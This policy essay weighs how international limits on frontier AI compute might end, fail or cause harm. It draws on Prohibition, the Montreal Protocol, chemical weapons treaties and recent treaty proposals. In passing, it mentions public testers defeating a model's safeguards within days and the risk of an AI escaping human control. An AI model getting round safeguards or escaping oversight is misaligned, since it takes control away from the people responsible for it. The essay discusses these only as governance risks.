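In 1930 Morris Sheppard, a senator who had helped write the Prohibition amendment, said its repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Repeal, which took effect on December 5, 1933, needed the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and no one had ever repealed an amendment before.

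By then Prohibition's opponents were rich and well organised. Members of the du Pont family paid for one campaign, partly because they hoped alcohol taxes would replace income tax. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican, led a women's organisation that claimed more than a million members, which made it hard to present Prohibition as something wives and mothers wanted. Voters could also see the gangs, the corruption and the illegal bars.

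The Depression also gave the federal government a financial reason to end Prohibition. Alcohol had supplied around a third of federal revenue before the income tax began in 1913, and income tax receipts fell by more than 60 percent between 1930 and 1933. The economists Donald Boudreaux and Adam Pritchard have argued that this loss was decisive in bringing about repeal. It is hard to be sure, because the Depression also brought a landslide for the Democrats, who had promised repeal. Congress then sent the repeal amendment to specially elected state conventions, bypassing legislatures in which rural supporters of Prohibition were strong. The amendment let each state stay dry if it wished, so repeal did not require persuading those supporters to accept alcohol in their own states.

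| Control | What it took to end it | Who felt the cost | Who opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, 1920–33 | A constitutional amendment | Drinkers, city residents, taxpayers | Rich donors and mass organisations |
| Bulk phone records, 2001–15 | No action, once the law expired | Phone users, after the 2013 leak | Civil liberties groups, technology companies, members of both parties |
| Sanctions on Iraq, 1990–2003 | A Security Council vote without a veto | Iraqis | Iraq, campaigners, some Council members |
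| War authorisation, since 2001 | An act of Congress | Detainees, people abroad, soldiers | A small group from both parties |

The control that was legally hardest to repeal ended sooner than two of the others, so legal difficulty does not explain which controls lasted. In the two cases that ended through ordinary politics, many of the people harmed could vote, and reformers offered a milder replacement, with state alcohol laws in one case and records kept by the phone companies in the other. Iraqis had no vote in the Security Council. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

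### Exit terms in AI proposals

Treaties seldom include conditions for ending them once they are no longer needed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined major weapons and environmental agreements and found none with criteria for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most only let dissatisfied members withdraw.

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty follows this pattern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with no end date. A council led by the United States and China could change the terms by consensus, and a conference would review the treaty every three years. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other members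 could still attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence. The paper suggests conditions for lifting the ban, such as a years-long record of success in making AI systems safe and a consensus that the methods work, but leaves the details open.

Lennart Finke proposes a treaty limiting compute that would last five years. In that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit, which the members would have to agree to. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could withdraw on four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a leading data centre has been built.

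The two designs give opposite results when governments disagree. Suppose the United States and China each independently have an 80 percent chance of wanting the limit to continue, and neither withdraws. Under Scher and colleagues' rule, both must agree to lift the limit, so it stays in place with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent. If both must agree to extend it, as in Finke's plan, the probability is 0.8², or 64 percent. The second figure falls quickly as more members join, and Finke suggests letting a smaller group decide.

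Someone must also judge whether AI has become safe enough to lift the limit. Finke considers giving this job to a council of experts, but governments may rank the risks differently and resent its verdict. Companies would work to pass the council's test, whether or not they had removed the danger. In one test of an AI model's safeguards, people spent 3,000 hours without finding a method that defeated them on all ten forbidden requests. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A test could also keep the limit in place after it was no longer needed. If lifting the limit required a record free of AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident.

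National lawmakers have paid more attention to starting controls than to ending them. A June 2026 draft bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte included a three-year time limit, but it applied to blocking state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that by December, none of the three main bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold for the Act's strictest rules. That power lasts five years and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, so it is closer to permanent than temporary.

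### Ending too soon

Limits on large training runs would most hurt a few very rich companies, which are far better organised than airline passengers or Guantanamo detainees. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July, after lobbying by Nvidia, it said it would allow them again. Officials stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule after four months. Controls on powerful AI companies are therefore more likely to end too early than to last too long. The risk of controls outlasting their purpose is greater when they burden scattered people, as with the scanning of users' chats or identity checks that shut out foreign students.

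An expiry date can make a control more likely to end early. After 2007, American chemical plants that held dangerous materials had to meet federal security standards and could check workers' names against a list of suspected terrorists. The law needed renewal in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked a quick vote, and the programme lapsed. Paul reasonably objected that nobody had shown the programme to be effective, but letting it lapse did not settle whether it worked.

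An AI treaty that ended on a known date would also give companies time to prepare for its end. If the compute needed to train a model to a given capability kept falling threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then after a five-year cap developers would need only 1/243 (1/3⁵) as much as at the start. A cap would probably slow this progress, but developers who expected it to end could still stockpile chips and plan their next training runs, and the first runs afterwards might bring a sudden jump in capabilities.

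The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran addressed the fear of lifting controls too early by making the decision reversible. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any permanent member that was party to the deal could bring them back, and no other member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, over objections from Russia and China. An AI treaty could similarly raise its compute limit in steps and let either great power restore the old one. But restoring the limit would not remove a dangerous model already trained, and if its weights had leaked, no government could recall it. Each increase would therefore have to be small enough for inspectors to test the resulting models before allowing another.

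## Whether these cases are a fair guide to AI

Prohibition, the drug war and the invasion of Iraq are well documented largely because they went badly. They are useful for learning how a control does damage, but they cannot show how often controls do damage or which warning signs matter. Suppose governments have run 200 risk-control regimes, 20 of them did serious harm, and 15 of those 20 had a black market. Someone who studies only the 20 will find a black market in three quarters of them and conclude that black markets are a strong warning sign. But if 90 of the other 180 regimes also had one, only 15 of the 105 regimes with black markets did serious harm. Serious harm would then be more common in regimes with a black market (14 percent) than in those without one (5 percent), but most regimes with a black market would not have done serious harm.

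Regimes with small side effects are therefore a necessary comparison. The most useful are the treaties on ozone-destroying gases and chemical weapons.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Every country eventually joined the treaty. UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, written by a panel that advises the treaty's members, confirms that they have phased out nearly 99 percent of the banned substances.

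The benefit is unusually clear because chemistry gives a better idea than politics does of what would have happened otherwise. Emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by mid-century, according to the atmospheric scientist Laura Revell, quoted in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025). Single years are poor evidence either way. Antarctic ozone loss in 2025 peaked at more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization (2026). The loss was greater in 2026 because of the weather, but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, says the long-term recovery is still on track. Space debris and emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials could delay the recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's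 *Repair delayed* (2026).

Yet the Montreal Protocol had unequal rules, a large black market and a good deal of substitution. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, so China could go on making CFCs after the European Union and the United States had stopped. By the mid-1990s, a kilogram that cost $2 in China sold for $35 in Europe, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a history by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that sent undercover buyers to meet the smugglers. A Florida prosecutor said CFCs were the most valuable contraband coming through Miami after cocaine. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by the industry body EFCTC, puts the illegal trade at up to 38,000 tons a year, a fifth the size of the legal trade.

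That markup was far larger than the one on smuggled AI chips, and larger than most estimates for bootleg whiskey. But the trade led to nothing like the murders and poisonings of the 1920s. CFC smugglers sold a refrigerant that worked, and they depended on false paperwork more than on territory. They labelled new gas as recycled, which was legal to import, or declared that a shipment was only passing through on its way to Latin America.

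Governments also strengthened the treaty and prosecuted smugglers. In 1997 the members agreed to license imports and exports, and a fund set up under the treaty later paid China to close its CFC plants by 2007 instead of 2010. American courts convicted 119 people of smuggling between 1998 and mid-2003. Smuggling continued, and some smugglers moved on to the replacement gases when governments restricted those too. In 2022 police in Spain arrested 27 people in a refrigerant smuggling network with links to the drug trade.

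Those replacements were a mild form of substitution. Manufacturers first switched to gases that did less damage to the ozone layer, then to gases that did not damage it but warmed the climate. The phase-out still helped the climate, because CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. The replacements were safer than CFCs, whereas drinkers and heroin users often ended up with something more dangerous than what the law had taken away.

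### The ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its 193 members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. Unlike the NPT, it exempts no great power. The United States and Russia had the largest stocks and had to destroy them under inspection. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines the Chemical Weapons Convention and four other security arrangements for lessons about AI. Any member of the convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of another with as little as 12 hours' notice. The inspected country may not refuse, but it may cover equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. American chemical companies helped work out the inspection rules and supported the treaty, even though it opened their own plants to inspectors.

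The convention has not always worked. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons, and members eventually suspended some of its rights. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so its most intrusive power remains untested. The ban was also fairly easy to accept, because countries with modern air forces or nuclear weapons had little military use for poison gas.

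A regime can cause little harm because it controls very little, so small side effects do not prove that it is a good one. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has hardly harmed anyone, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a plan for verification, partly to protect companies' secrets.

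### What differed

| | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | Alcohol prohibition | Limits on the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other refrigerants | Other weapons | None that drinkers wanted | Existing models for most users, nothing as good for a country that wants to lead |
| Equal treatment | Same end point, with more time for poorer countries | Same ban for every member | One national rule | Unequal in chip exports, undecided for a treaty |
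| Compensation | Money for new equipment and plant closures | Help with peaceful chemistry | None | Only proposals |
| Producers | Few | Eight countries declared stockpiles | Anyone with a still | Few chip makers, many model developers |

The Montreal Protocol had all four advantages, so its success alone does not show which of them mattered. The history of the smuggling suggests that supply and timing mattered a great deal, because the trade appeared when rich countries stopped production while poorer ones continued, and closing the Chinese plants removed its main source. It also suggests that unequal rules do less political damage when they favour the weaker members and have an end date, even if smugglers exploit the gap in the meantime.

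Governments could build equal treatment and compensation into an AI agreement, and for now the small number of chip makers helps them. They have much less influence over substitutes. A hospital could keep using its current models, but a country that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power will not accept an older model as a substitute.

CFCs also differ from AI in that their damage depends on the total amount emitted. If smugglers supply a tenth of the old quantity, the treaty still prevents about nine tenths of the emissions. A ban on superintelligence, however, could fail completely because of one developer. The Montreal Protocol is therefore encouraging about side effects but a poor guide to whether an AI ban would work.

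### Forty-three works on one analogy

Most research that draws lessons for AI from earlier controls looks at nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that software is hard to detect, private companies do most AI development, experts disagree about the danger, and AI develops quickly and unpredictably.

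AI does differ from nuclear technology in the ways critics list, but nuclear history is still relevant. A difference matters only if it changes how a control leads to harm. Because AI is widely used, a broad restriction has larger side effects. Governments are tempted to monitor more intrusively because software is hard to detect, and rules go out of date sooner because progress is fast. Disagreement about the danger makes it harder to get consent and easier to abuse claims of a threat. Most of these differences are therefore reasons to expect a nuclear-style regime for AI to work less well than the original and do more damage.

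Private ownership is more mixed, since companies can take a government to court but can also lobby it to lift a control too early.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ. The comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals respectable because serious people once made similar ones. The warnings need more care than this implies, because anyone who says that a failed nuclear policy would also fail for AI is assuming that the causes of the failure are present again. The carry-over test is meant to check that assumption. The review also left out works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case in enough depth, or that made no recommendations for AI. Its finding that the analogy is useful therefore comes mostly from authors who already thought so, since an author who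 thought nuclear history had nothing to teach would have had little reason to write a work that qualified.

Several of the 43 works acknowledge the deeper limit that the nuclear age happened only once. Nobody can rerun 1946 with a better American offer to see whether the Soviet Union would have accepted it.

Historians also doubt some of the supposed contrasts between these cases and AI. Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses. This counts against the view, often expressed, that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none. Governments negotiated the line over decades and adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones.

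*The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) classes advanced AI with information technologies such as the internet and automation, for which governments have at best agreed on informal international arrangements. Binding treaties mostly cover things that kill directly, such as nuclear and chemical weapons. If AI follows the path of other information technologies, too little control is a likelier problem than harsh control. But the paper compares only international arrangements, so it leaves out strict national rules such as the American export controls on encryption. Advanced AI may also be easier to control because it depends on chips and data centres that a government can find.

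The historical record also has to leave out the worst outcome of too little control, though it can include any number of disasters caused by too much. If a technology had ever ended civilisation for lack of control, nobody would be here to study it.

### Resilience instead of control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against restricting access to AI. They use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits who can have powerful AI, including export controls, licences for developers and bans on open weights. They expect such policies to fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They argue that governments would need "increasingly draconian measures" to keep the policies working.

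Nonproliferation is also brittle, in their view, because a society that relies on keeping a model's weights secret has no other defence if somebody leaks them. With fewer models available, more services would share the same weaknesses, as Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. Only the few permitted companies could study the strongest systems closely enough to make them safer.

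Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and checks on synthetic DNA orders work similarly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they note that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download. Attackers had these programs too, but defenders could use them better because defenders had fuller access to their own systems.

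Their feasibility argument is strong for existing models but weaker for future ones. The later essay says that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. That is true of copying a model, but training a leading one still depends on scarce chips. The essay also estimates that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those that anyone can get. If so, a control gains little time, though even a few months could be enough to repair the most important software.

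Brittleness is a good argument against relying on nonproliferation alone, but a country can pursue both nonproliferation and resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, which requires money from legislatures and cooperation among many agencies. This neglect is a serious weakness in a plan that depends on governments building resilience well.

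The conflict is sharper over open weights. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open weights because they spread power and help defenders, but concede that releasing them could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. No compromise addresses both worries, since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published.

They also argue on moral grounds that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a reasonable objection to a permanent licensing system founded on one theory of AI. But reasonable people also reject the belief that advanced AI is safe, and those who would bear the risk have not consented to it. The principle is therefore a better reason to require strong evidence for restrictions than to rule them out.

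The historical examples in the later essay are also selective. Encryption and free flaw-finding tools are cases in which openness turned out well. A list of technologies that governments should have restricted earlier, such as leaded petrol and asbestos, would support restriction.

### Control as the greater danger

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, is more hostile to global control. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he calls a worldwide regulator "unwise and unlikely to work". He argues that countries will not give up a capability their rivals are building, and that some will sign a treaty and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. He also warns that the surveillance needed to enforce a ban could lead to a global tyranny, itself a catastrophe. He prefers constant communication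 among governments, professional standards and informal agreements, though he accepts that some weapons may need firmer rules.

The objections that a regime would be too weak to stop AI research and that it would lead to tyranny can both be right, because a regime can be ineffective abroad and oppressive at home, as drug prohibition has often been. The fear of tyranny applies poorly to counting chips in large data centres. It applies best to proposals for watching every researcher or computer, such as Nick Bostrom's, at which Thierer aims much of his criticism.

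A later post in *Articles by Adam Thierer* describes authoritarian control of computing as a "very real" existential risk and dangerous superintelligence as a hypothetical one. Both are hypothetical, since no democracy has become a dictatorship by licensing data centres and no AI has taken over a country. Thierer's 2023 study also relied on the claim that people could do AI research at home on consumer hardware, which is true of much research but not of training a leading model.

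A recent episode supports some of this scepticism. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Anthropic said the weakness that worried officials could already be reproduced in rival systems. If that is right, the order inconvenienced every customer and removed little danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in making that claim, and one hurried order is weak evidence against a rule that would cover all companies equally.

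### The case for strict limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligence, supports a halt. In its treaty proposal, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and no other industry is allowed to run a risk nearly that large.

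Besides limiting the largest training runs, the treaty would require authorities to approve and monitor medium-sized ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Governments would also restrict research on better training methods so that efficiency gains don't undermine the limits, and would enforce this by interviewing researchers and encouraging whistleblowers. According to the proposal, bans on research are "normally a bad idea", but this one would probably affect only thousands or tens of thousands of people.

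Scher and colleagues answer critics who fear authoritarian government by arguing that the present course is worse. A company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They also doubt that resilience is enough, because some attacks may stay much cheaper than the defence against them and attackers may move before defenders have finished their repairs.

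The reply about resilience is persuasive for biological weapons, where a vaccine takes far longer to distribute than a virus takes to spread. The argument from a 10 percent risk is incomplete. It shows that doing nothing is hard to defend, but not that this treaty would remove most of the risk. Scher and colleagues say they can't easily predict how well their safeguards would work, and that secret projects could defeat them. A policy's value depends on how much it lowers the risk, and this treaty may remove only a small part of the 10 percent.

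Support for strict limits has continued since the proposal appeared. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That may be true, but a government that thinks the danger is small could still want to build it first.

### Keeping the control and changing the design

There are many options between a halt and no regulation. Hoover Institution (2026) points to Underwriters Laboratories, a private American organisation that began testing products for safety in the 1890s. Insurers, retailers and building codes adopted its standards until manufacturers could hardly sell products that didn't meet them. This required no treaty, and a bad standard was fairly easy to replace.

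Wasil and colleagues argue for stronger measures, concluding that agreements need real verification, enough technical experts to keep up with new developments, and benefits that make membership worthwhile. Their five cases cannot show how much each feature contributes, since most had several and all had violations. The changes to the Montreal Protocol are better evidence that redesign can work, because members altered the rules in response to a specific harm.

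But the Montreal Protocol's members had decades to learn, and each mistake led only to some extra CFCs. Revising rules after mistakes suits AI dangers that give warnings, such as fraud or cyberattacks. It is less reassuring for a system that escapes human control, because there might be no time to revise the treaty. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* adds that past efforts to regulate new technologies were far from universally successful and that AI will probably be harder to regulate.

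The camps do agree on some measures. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend developer transparency, accident reporting and whistleblower protection however AI develops. These measures would also help anyone trying to enforce a treaty.

### What one percentage point is worth

With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. For comparison, the 2011 household survey in Iraq put the war's death toll at about 405,000. A simple formula shows how large a cut in risk a control needs to justify its own harm:

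cut needed = expected deaths the control causes / 8 billion

| What the control causes | Expected deaths | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| As many deaths as the Iraq war, for certain | 405,000 | 0.005 percentage points |
| One percentage point more risk of a war that kills a billion people | 10 million | 0.125 percentage points |
| Ten percentage points more risk of the same war | 100 million | 1.25 percentage points |
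| One percentage point more risk of a lasting world tyranny, counted as half as bad as extinction | Equivalent to 40 million | 0.5 percentage points |

Ordinary side effects matter very little on this scale. Someone confident that a control cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point should accept it even if it does as much damage as the Iraq war, unless a less harmful control would cut the risk as much. Counting future generations would give extinction far more weight, but it would also give more weight to a permanent tyranny.

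Delaying medical advances is one everyday harm that could be large enough to matter. About 60 million people die each year. If a halt delayed these advances by ten years, and they would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 60 million more people would die, nearly as many as the percentage point saves. Nobody knows whether AI would bring such advances so soon, and Scher and colleagues would exempt safe specialised systems from a halt. The objection is serious for a long halt but hardly applies to a month-long safety test.

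The size of the cut in extinction risk is much less certain than the arithmetic. Suppose one person thinks the risk is 10 percent and that a treaty would halve it, while another thinks the risk is 0.1 percent and that the treaty would remove a twentieth of it. The first expects a cut of 5 percentage points and the second expects 0.005, a thousandth as much. For the second person, the treaty's expected benefit would barely match the harm if it caused another Iraq war.

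Narayanan and Kapoor object to such calculations altogether. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, but no similar record exists for AI catastrophes, so the figures are personal guesses that differ by orders of magnitude. They also point out that the true risk might be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements all but ruled out an impact.

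This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates, but governments still have to choose, and one that rejects a control is also acting on a judgment about the risk. If there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, and a real danger would mean a 10 percent risk of extinction, the risk as judged today is 1 percent. The asteroid case is a useful guide to timing, because it made sense to keep measuring before launching anything. For AI, that favours research and reversible controls, as long as governments are likely to learn whether the danger is real before it arrives.

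A control can also increase the danger. A treaty enforced by attacks on the data centres of a nuclear-armed country might raise the risk of war by more than it lowers the risk from AI. A surveillance system built to find every unauthorised training run might later come under the control of a government that can't be trusted with it. Opponents should have to support such claims with evidence too, since anyone can make a proposal look too dangerous by assuming that it adds a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

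Ordinary side effects become decisive when two controls offer similar protection. If inspecting large data centres cuts the risk as much as searching personal computers, the inspections are plainly better. Side effects can also reduce the protection. Resentment might keep a country out of a treaty, or smuggling might supply the one project the treaty was meant to prevent. Either outcome would cause far more expected deaths than the resentment or smuggling does directly.
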